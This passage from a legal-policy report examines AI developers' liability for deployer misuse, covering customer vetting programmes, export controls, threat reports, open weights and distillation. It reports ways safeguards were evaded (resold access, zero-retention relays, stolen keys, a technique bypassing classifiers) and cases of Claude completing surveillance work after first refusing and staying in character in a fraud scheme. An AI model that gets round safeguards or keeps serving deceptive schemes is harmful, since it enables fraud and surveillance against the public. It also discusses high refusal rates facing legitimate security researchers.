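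A statute that required AI developers to look for suspicious deployers could have similar effects, even if it gave victims no right to sue. It would help a victim argue that the developer owed a duty, and the victim could use the developer's own reports and records as evidence that it had ignored a warning. Developers would therefore have good reason to ask for a safe harbour in return for accepting these duties.

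The opioid settlement also addressed the limits of what a single supplier can know. A pharmacy could buy moderate amounts from several distributors, and none of them would see an unusual total. The three companies agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their data on each pharmacy, so that each company can judge an order against everything the pharmacy buys from all three.

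## Customer vetting and restricted access for AI models

Some AI developers already vet customers, mostly by choice, much as sellers of precursor chemicals do. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for proof of identity, a description of the intended work and a promise not to pass access on, mainly from customers who want a model's full abilities in hacking or advanced biology. They ask far fewer questions of a deployer that wants an ordinary model for a phone service.

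### Usage policies and country restrictions

Deployers accept a usage policy when they sign up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both prohibit fraud, and a deployer that lets its users commit fraud risks losing access. Anthropic's policy adds conditions for some sensitive fields. If a deployer's product gives the public legal or medical advice, for example, a qualified professional must review the advice and the deployer must disclose that it uses AI. In the phone-agent case, such a policy would let the developer cut off the deployer after learning of the fraud, but the ban on fraud would not itself require the deployer to find out who its 5,000 customers are.

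OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse customers in certain countries, including China. OpenAI began blocking Chinese users of its API in mid-2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve. To enforce this, Anthropic needs to know who owns a customer, which it can't learn from a payment card. Since 2025, OpenAI has also required organisations to have a person's government ID verified before using certain advanced models through the API.

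### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

In February 2026, OpenAI began vetting customers who wanted to use its models' hacking abilities. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer trying to repair software or a criminal trying to break into it. A model that refuses both is useless to the programmer, so OpenAI chose to check the person as well as the request.

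OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and describes two levels above standard access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware, though the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards at this level. Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking, which approved organisations may use to test systems they own or have permission to test. The most advanced of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval.

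OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models at different access levels completed advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0 per cent of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access.

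Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026) adds that they must pass a check of their government identity document. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they plan. OpenAI then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could do for security more widely. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

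The contract, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, closely resembles a chemical buyer's declaration of use. The customer warrants that its application is true and must report any important change. Only its own staff may use the access, and it must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. If a breach harms an outsider who then makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost with no upper limit, though OpenAI can recover only what the customer is able to pay.

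Daybreak customers may not build the extra abilities into products for their own customers, so OpenAI avoids the main difficulty in the phone-agent case, where the wrongdoers are strangers who signed up with another company. The exception is a partner programme in which OpenAI lets chosen companies embed its models in security products and helps them build "safeguards and controls". Under the American component rule, this help could count as substantial participation in the design, so OpenAI may take on more legal risk with the partners it supervises most closely.

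### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced both on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to an older, weaker model. They also screened for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions set off a classifier.

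Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had the hacking safeguards lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. It planned a separate programme to give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards in place. Similarly, a chemical company needs a reason to sell a customer each controlled substance, even if it already trusts that customer with another.

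By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offered the newest version through two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, security applicants must supply details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their work, and a statement about their own security controls. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, which is for defensive work.

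Developers have more difficulty vetting customers who reach a model through another company. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that OpenAI may know less about who is using its models on such platforms and why, and may limit access there. Anthropic requires customers who use Claude through another company's product to apply for access through that company. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic admits only customers who use a monitoring system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

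### What the law requires

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires AI developers to identify their customers and ask how they intend to use the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Both laws address catastrophes rather than ordinary fraud, and a developer could comply with them without vetting any deployer.

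California's SB 53 can make a voluntary practice enforceable, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If the framework says that only vetted customers will get a certain model, the developer has to follow that rule. This may lead cautious developers to promise less in their frameworks.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a suitable precaution, but developers may choose a different one.

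American sanctions forbid dealings with listed people and companies, so developers have good reason to check names against the lists. Export controls can also forbid a sale to someone developing weapons. These rules prohibit particular transactions but, unlike precursor law, don't establish a routine procedure for every customer, so the seller has to work out how to avoid the prohibited ones.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

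Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the order behind the suspension the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The firm warns that such an order can also reach access through APIs. A deployer whose product uses one of these models might therefore have to find out its users' nationalities.

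Officials let Mythos 5 return first to a group of government-approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and lifted the controls on 30 June. For those few days, the government in effect licensed the model's buyers. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic made these commitments under pressure, and they do not bind other developers.

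### An earlier proposal for cloud companies

The best-known plan for compulsory checks applied to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in October 2023, borrowed the "know your customer" rules that banks use to verify their clients. Cloud companies would keep records, identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and report high-risk customers to the government. A cloud company can also stop its service at any time, while a chip maker cannot take back a chip it has sold.

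The scheme was meant to identify who was building powerful models, so it would have missed companies that only used them. The deployer in the phone-agent case would have been far below any threshold.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month, required the Commerce Department to write similar rules for foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rule was final. In May 2025 the department instead published guidance for cloud companies on warning signs that a customer might be training models for foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence. Customer checks still spread in 2026, but model developers introduced them, and for a narrower group of customers.

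### Translating the chemical rules

A legal duty to vet AI customers would first need a list of what it covers, like the list of chemicals. Listing whole models would be too crude, since Fable and Mythos are the same model. Officials would do better to list capabilities, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw or designing a virus.

The United Nations lists a chemical when traffickers already use it often and the harm is serious. That test is too slow for a capability that could help someone start an epidemic. Anthropic, for example, extended its restrictions from a narrow set of questions about biological weapons to most of biology and chemistry because it was no longer certain that the narrow set was enough. Telephone impersonation would easily meet the test, because fraudsters already use it, but it has so many legitimate uses that it would belong with acetone on the list with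 lighter controls.

Officials would also have to remove capabilities from the list once customers could easily get them elsewhere, because vetting would then achieve little. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic and its partners have proposed judging the severity of a safeguard failure partly by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, and officials could decide what to list in the same way.

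Precursor law exempts buyers below a threshold quantity, and a similar threshold would work reasonably well for telephone fraud. Suppose each fraudulent firm steals its $1 million over a year, the average victim loses $5,000, and one call in 500 succeeds. The firm then needs 200 victims and 100,000 calls, or more than 8,000 a month. Checking only customers who make over 2,000 calls a month would catch it. If 1,000 of the 5,000 customers exceeded that threshold, the checks would cost $80,000 a year instead of $400,000. The fraudsters could stay below the threshold by splitting their calls across five accounts, so the deployer would have to look for linked accounts, as chemical sellers with several branches already must.

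The amount of output is a poor guide to other dangers. Even one good answer about a pathogen could be dangerous, and one working exploit can be used against thousands of computers.

The declaration of use is the easiest part to copy, because OpenAI and Anthropic already collect one for their restricted models. It would be useful to ask an ordinary deployer what it sells, who its customers are, and how it checks them. A developer could also require each deployer to certify that it makes those checks, much as American shops certify that they follow the rules on selling cold medicine. A false answer to OpenAI is currently only a breach of contract, whereas a British chemical buyer who lies in a declaration commits a crime.

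Suspicious orders are harder to define for AI models. A chemical seller can compare the size of an order with the buyer's business, but a request for an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a thief. A developer can find signs of misuse by comparing requests with the customer's declaration, for example when a dental practice's phone agent introduces itself as a bank. A developer that never asked what the customer does would have nothing to compare the call with.

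### Where models differ from chemicals

A chemical company can sell a customer acetone but refuse to sell them ephedrine. A general-purpose model has its useful and dangerous abilities in the same set of weights, so the developer has to separate them with safeguards that make mistakes. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. After the June order, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks ordinary programming work more often.

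The phone service may have no dangerous ability to remove, because a genuine bank and a fraudster need the same fluent, polite voice. A developer vetting customers can tell the two apart only by finding out who they are.

The other major difference is that model weights can be copied. A drug maker uses up the precursor and has to buy more, which gives the seller another chance to notice suspicious behavior. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights never needs to come back, and can give copies to others at almost no cost. A developer could vet the first people to download an open model, but one dishonest recipient could defeat the vetting by sharing the weights.

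A developer that hosts its model has more control than a chemical seller, because the customer never receives the model and has to return for every answer. A rival can still train a model on those answers, so Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such attempts. Vetting is therefore most useful for hosted models with abilities that open models don't yet have, and that advantage may not last long.

### Objections to vetting

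Vetting reduces customers' privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps all requests to its Mythos models for 30 days by default, and these may include a company's unpublished security flaws or a laboratory's research. Anthropic says it won't train models on this data, will log every time a person looks at it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would protect privacy somewhat more by running automated checks on data that stays on the customer's own systems. This would help large organisations more than small customers without such systems. For the phone service, a record of who the customer is would be much less intrusive than recordings of its calls.

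Vetting also tends to exclude small firms and independent researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved three hours later. It infers that approval goes to people with published work tied to a particular organisation, which would leave out a talented beginner who has neither the publications nor the affiliation.

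Applicants can find it impossible to challenge a refusal. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports being accepted instantly by Anthropic's programme but rejected by OpenAI's, even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they could do nothing. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's guidance, under which support cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical error in verification led it to remove some people's access and ask them to reapply.

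Secrecy about why an application failed can be justified, since a fraudster who learns the reason can write a better one. But the Drug Enforcement Administration must normally give a company notice and a chance of a hearing before refusing or revoking its registration. A statute that required vetting could give AI customers similar protections.

The broadest objection is that private companies are deciding who may do what. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time. That reduces favouritism, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria. After the June order, Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Public rules would at least let customers know the criteria and argue about them. They would not necessarily be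 less restrictive, since the June order left every customer without the models for more than two weeks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of War rejected limits that Anthropic placed on the use of its Claude models. The department was a deployer because it used the models in its own systems and through contractors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

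Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 to write AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

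The department could have ended the contract and bought another company's model, as any dissatisfied customer might. Its decision went further and covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's information systems. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

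On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the department, finding "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. The same ability lets a developer of hosted models update safeguards and cut off customers who misuse the models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision about a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.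 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about uses that the department regarded as lawful, so it is a poor guide to what a developer should do about a deployer's crimes. It does show how vulnerable a voluntary limit can be to pressure from a customer. A chemical seller can tell a customer who refuses to state a purpose that the law forbids the sale, whereas Anthropic could point only to its own contract, and its customer had the power to penalise it for insisting.

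## Whether developers can foresee and stop misuse by deployers

Negligence law, the liability shield for gun makers and the chemical rules rest on different views of how much a supplier can know and do about a crime several steps away. The right approach for AI depends largely on how much developers can see of what deployers do.

### Three descriptions of the same harm

The more general the description of a harm, the easier the harm is to foresee. Every developer that bans fraud in its usage policy has foreseen it. Voice fraud is more specific but nearly as easy to foresee. In August 2024, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations. In the card, OpenAI warned that human-sounding synthetic voices could increase fraud through impersonation, and it restricted the model to preset voices. It is much harder to foresee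 that a particular deployer's customers will commit fraud.

The precautions a developer can justify depend on how specific its knowledge of the misuse is. A developer that knows only that fraud exists can do little more than forbid it. If it knows that phone agents are useful to impersonators, it can ask every deployer selling phone agents how it checks its customers. The developer needs evidence about a particular deployer to justify cutting that deployer off.

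A developer can get some of that evidence from simple arithmetic. Suppose 0.4 per cent of the firms that buy phone agents are fraudulent, as in the phone-agent case, and that these firms choose deployers at random. A deployer with 100 customers has about a one in three chance of serving at least one fraudster. With 5,000 customers and no checks, it is almost certain to serve several. The developer can therefore predict, before receiving any complaints, that some of a large deployer's customers will commit fraud, although it cannot tell which ones. As with negligent entrustment, this general prediction is a good reason to ask large deployers about their checks, but not to treat any one of them as an accomplice.

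### Whether there are too many uses to foresee

The main argument against expecting developers to foresee misuse is that a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming, and that each use has its own dangers. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, which reveal little about any particular harm. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, and looking at everyone who contributes to the risk in a given use.

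Ramakrishnan calls the range of foreseeable misuse "vast". This is a good argument against asking a developer to plan for everything, and it limits how much care is reasonable, because a company cannot take every precaution at once. But it does not show that the common misuses are hard to predict.

Developers have identified the misuses that worry them most. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with weapons. Their later risk frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking. These frameworks mostly leave out ordinary fraud, which the companies address elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three steps: making contact (the "ping"), stirring up emotion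 (the "zing") and taking the money (the "sting"). A company that knows how scammers use its models would have difficulty arguing that it did not expect scams.

A developer also does not have to predict the details of a misuse, because courts generally ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In one recent case, a group linked to Iranian security agencies used Claude to help build a browser extension that looked like a tool for prayer times and secretly collected people's identities from social networks. Nobody could have predicted that combination, but disguising spyware as a useful program is an old trick. The argument that a model has too many uses for its developer to foresee misuse is most persuasive when the kind of harm is also new.

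### What developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on people they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a deployer that deceived its users on a large scale. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play about three-quarters of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired real people to make video calls, which helped convince users that the rest were real.

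No single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, which can be a lawful product. The advertising and the charges made this one fraudulent, and neither appeared in the messages. Anthropic also found a few exchanges in which the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model continued in character.

A developer that knew what the studio was selling could have compared the apps' advertising with their traffic. But the studio had obtained access through resellers and many throwaway accounts, so it would probably have answered a questionnaire falsely. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared its findings with other developers, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews.

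OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer over a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that similarly combined automated and human deception. The scammers advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men, and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them on to Telegram. There, staff and automated messages pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers were careless about hiding this from OpenAI. One user gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice, and the group used ChatGPT for bookkeeping and for daily reports on how much they could take from each victim.

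In both cases, the deployer itself was the criminal. The reports contain less about honest deployers whose customers commit fraud, as in the phone-agent case. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services that create false identities, but these were run by criminals selling AI tools to other criminals, not by careless businesses with a few bad customers.

Developers sort their misuse cases mainly by the type of harm or the group responsible, so it is hard to tell how often the culprit is a deployer. The best available figures are on hacking and come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Eighty per cent had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, which suggests that most of these hackers dealt with Anthropic directly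 rather than through another company's product. Fraud may well be different, since a swindler needs a way to reach the public and a deployer's product can provide one.

### How quickly they acted

The reports do not consistently include the time between the first misuse and the ban, but some cases show how long misuse can last. Members of one extortion group used an AI key stolen from a victim for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist who attacked political parties ran a month-long campaign with stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' real owners. Anthropic says the keys in both cases came from customers' systems, not its own.

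A ban can also be short-lived, because banning an account is much easier than excluding the person or company behind it. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but its operator was back within days. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities, lost one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another.

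A court would care more about how a developer responded once it had a warning, and would not expect it to catch every deployer's misuse immediately. If deployers created accounts with false identities, that is some evidence that the developer's checks were weak, but also that the deployers worked hard to get past them.

### What the reports cannot show

Threat reports cover only the misuse that developers found, so readers cannot tell from them how much was missed. The published cases are also a selection: Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out many small or well-hidden operations. They found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, but acknowledge that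 better detection may explain part of the increase.

The amount of harm is also uncertain. OpenAI estimated from the Cambodian scammers' own messages that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it could not check whether those messages were true. A criminal may exaggerate to impress a supervisor, and a victim who never learns that a model was involved will not report the harm to its developer.

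The companies also choose what to publish about themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese competitors copy its models, and in arguing that customers should apply for access to the most sensitive abilities. Its report does include failures, such as surveillance work that Claude first refused and then carried out when the user asked again. Outsiders have little evidence to check these accounts against. Cen and colleagues, for instance, warn that their map of the AI supply chain leaves out private deals because it relies on public documents.

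The reports are therefore good evidence that developers can detect some misuse by deployers, but weak evidence about how much they miss. The first point matters more for a negligence claim, because a developer that has caught dishonest deployers before will find it difficult to argue that looking for them is impossible.

### How useful imperfect monitoring can be

A monitoring system can make many mistakes and still be worthwhile. Suppose the developer in the phone-agent case can read the traffic on its servers and tell the deployer's customers apart, and its system flags 90 per cent of fraudulent firms and 2 per cent of honest ones. It would flag 18 of the 20 fraudulent firms and about 100 of the 4,980 honest ones, so only around 15 per cent of the flagged firms would be fraudulent.

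Cutting off all 118 customers on that list would punish five or six honest firms for every fraudulent one. The deployer could instead check them all for less than $10,000, at its usual cost of $80 each, compared with $400,000 for checking every customer. The developer would also have to pay for the monitoring, and the checks would miss some of the 18 fraudulent firms. Even so, reasonable care might mean using the model's traffic to decide which customers the deployer should check.

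### What developers cannot see

This arrangement fails if the developer cannot read or keep the traffic. Some businesses obtain zero data retention terms, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. An automatic filter can still examine each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot later reconstruct a scheme from past requests. That matters in cases like the dating apps, where each conversation looked harmless alone.

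The virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic. Anthropic discovered the platform after a safety filter blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. After Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero-retention terms. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires evidence about the customer and its institution, and at least some retained data. A developer that offers a deployer zero-retention terms gives up some of its ability to detect misuse, so it has more reason to investigate that deployer before giving it access.

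When access to a model is resold, the developer may know the reseller's name but not who is asking the questions. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. When someone uses a stolen key, the account belongs to an innocent business. Cutting off that business stops the thief but also interrupts service for its honest customers.

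Checking that an organisation has real employees may not reveal who controls it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operators secretly controlled. Its local staff apparently did not know, and much of what it published seems to have been their original research. A supplier that checked the centre's website and spoke to its staff would have found people doing real work in good faith.

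Many wrongdoers also divide their work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people who used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American developer in connection with an apparent surveillance operation. By October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that using several models was increasingly common. The dating-app studio used Claude for its invented personas, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for the human workers, and a separate model to edit pictures. Each developer might have seen only an ordinary request for a chatbot, some short replies or an edited photograph.

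Developers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. The clearinghouse that the opioid distributors agreed to fund goes further because it combines data on ordinary sales as well as confirmed abuse. A similar system for AI could reveal a deployer that buys a little from each developer, but it would also give competing developers sensitive information about one another's customers.

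### Services that make fake nude images

Commercial "nudify" services turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman or girl, into a fake nude image without her consent. This misuse is the services' purpose, so their operators cannot claim that a few bad customers deceived them.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city alleged that the sites relied on open-source image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion that others had trained further on pornography. It did not sue Stable Diffusion's developers. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

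When the first version of Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, it was foreseeable that companies would use it to make fake nude images of real people. An app called DeepNude had already offered that service in 2019, and the model's own documentation listed impersonating people without their consent as a misuse. Later in 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the model, removed most sexual images from the training data for version 2.0. Some users complained and kept using the older version. In August 2024, Runway, which had published version 1.5, took it down from Hugging Face, but people already had copies. The developers' precautions could improve later models but did not stop services from using the one already released.

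The publication *Indicator* studied 85 nudify sites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 54 let users sign in through Google. Those companies could withdraw their services at any time, just as a developer that hosts its own model can cut off access. This suggests that for open models, a duty to cut off a harmful deployer may be more useful if it applies to the companies that still supply that deployer.

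Criminals have misused hosted image models as well. In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using keys stolen from its customers to generate forbidden images through its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. It sued the group responsible in December and seized a website the group relied on. Microsoft later said the group had resold the access, with instructions for making intimate images of celebrities. The response took months, but Microsoft could cancel the keys, trace the activity and strengthen its safeguards, none of which Runway could do for a downloaded copy.

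A developer's control over its model prevents misuse only if the developer uses it. In January 2026, xAI restricted its Grok chatbot after users of the social network X had made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, the pictures had spread, and the public had protested. xAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it needed nobody's cooperation to change the product.

### Open weights before and after release

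A developer that releases open weights has to take nearly all its precautions beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, release it first through hosted access to see how people misuse it, or keep the weights private. It can also test what would happen if somebody deliberately made the model more harmful. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

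Such tests have limits because, as Ramakrishnan notes, people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release, and a small amount of extra training or software can improve its performance considerably. He also reports that researchers are trying to develop safeguards that survive modification but have not yet succeeded. A court should therefore ask what the developer could have learned before release, and not assume it could have discovered everything users later found.

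After releasing a model, the developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it. It can also warn deployers, ask websites to remove the old version, or sue anyone who breaks the licence. The developer can learn from the misuse when it decides whether to release its next model, and ignoring clear evidence then could itself be careless.

A developer's ban achieves little once a deployer runs a model on its own computers. According to Anthropic, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write most of the software in a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and could produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant from Claude, but the finished system used a local model, so the ban did not affect its operation.

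Releasing weights also has benefits. Ramakrishnan points out that outside researchers need them for much of their work on how models function, and that open release may prevent a few large companies from controlling advanced AI. Open weights also let a deployer keep confidential data on its own machines. Under a negligence rule, these benefits would count in the developer's favour, whereas a rule requiring every supplier to be able to cut off its customers would effectively ban open release.

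### How close open models are to the best

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. If Anthropic is right, the gap is not wider partly because developers of open models have trained them on the answers of hosted models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used such material for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also accuses Zhipu, another Chinese developer, of targeting the hacking abilities of American models before releasing GLM 5.3. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way.

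These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, though it says it has high confidence in them. If they are correct, a developer's customer checks may be useful for less time if it fails to detect distillation.

Whether an open model that is a few months behind is an adequate substitute depends on the particular misuse, not on the model's average score in tests. A model that is slightly worse at finding software flaws may miss the one a hacker needs. But models have for some time been fluent and quick enough to make a fraudster's phone calls.

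### Whether one developer's care makes a difference

If wrongdoers can easily switch to another model, one developer's precautions may move the harm without reducing it. In the phone-agent case, suppose as before that customer checks would prevent half of an expected $2 million annual loss from fraud. If 60 per cent of the fraud they blocked moved to other services, the checks would reduce total losses by only $400,000 a year, which is what they cost. If more of it moved, the checks would cost more than they saved.

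There is evidence that people switch models when one blocks them. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking abilities from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. In another case, OpenAI's model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without the model's help.

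The models that blocked users turn to instead are often worse. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the stronger ones blocked the requests. Anthropic estimates that this limited the help to mostly clerical tasks. People in countries that Anthropic does not serve use false identities and pay resellers to reach Claude, even though they could download other models for free. This suggests that they consider the free models worse, at least for the work they have in mind.

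It is risky to accept, as a general excuse, that a deployer refused by one developer could use another's model. If five developers that host their models could each avoid liability by pointing to the other four, none would have a reason to check its deployers, even if checks by all five would prevent most fraud by deployers. A statute that applied to all five would remove this excuse and leave open models as the main alternative. Negligence law can only partly do the same, since a victim ordinarily has to prove that care by the particular developer being sued would have prevented the loss.

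When a deployer's customers commit the misuse, the deployer's choice matters more than the fraudsters', because most of the fraudsters bought a finished phone service and may be unable to build one. If the developer requires customer checks, the deployer must either spend $400,000 a year on them or switch to a model whose supplier doesn't require them. If switching to an open model would cost the deployer $600,000 a year in extra expenses and dissatisfied customers, it would do better to stay and run the checks. If switching would cost only $100,000 a year, the deployer would leave, and the twenty fraudulent firms would probably go with it.

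## Who pays when the deployer cannot, and what liability does to disclosure

A developer that could have prevented a fraud is rarely the only company at fault. If the deployer shares the blame but cannot pay, either the victims or the developer must bear the deployer's part of the loss.

Small deployers also have less reason to be careful. In the phone-agent case, the deployer owns $2 million and, on the earlier assumption, faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a $20 million fraud. It cannot lose more than it owns, so lawsuits would cost it at most $200,000 a year on average, while customer checks cost $400,000. A deployer that cared only about money would skip the checks and risk bankruptcy. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

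### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was both developer and deployer, because it built its own models as well as the app, but its case shows what can happen to claims against a young AI company. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

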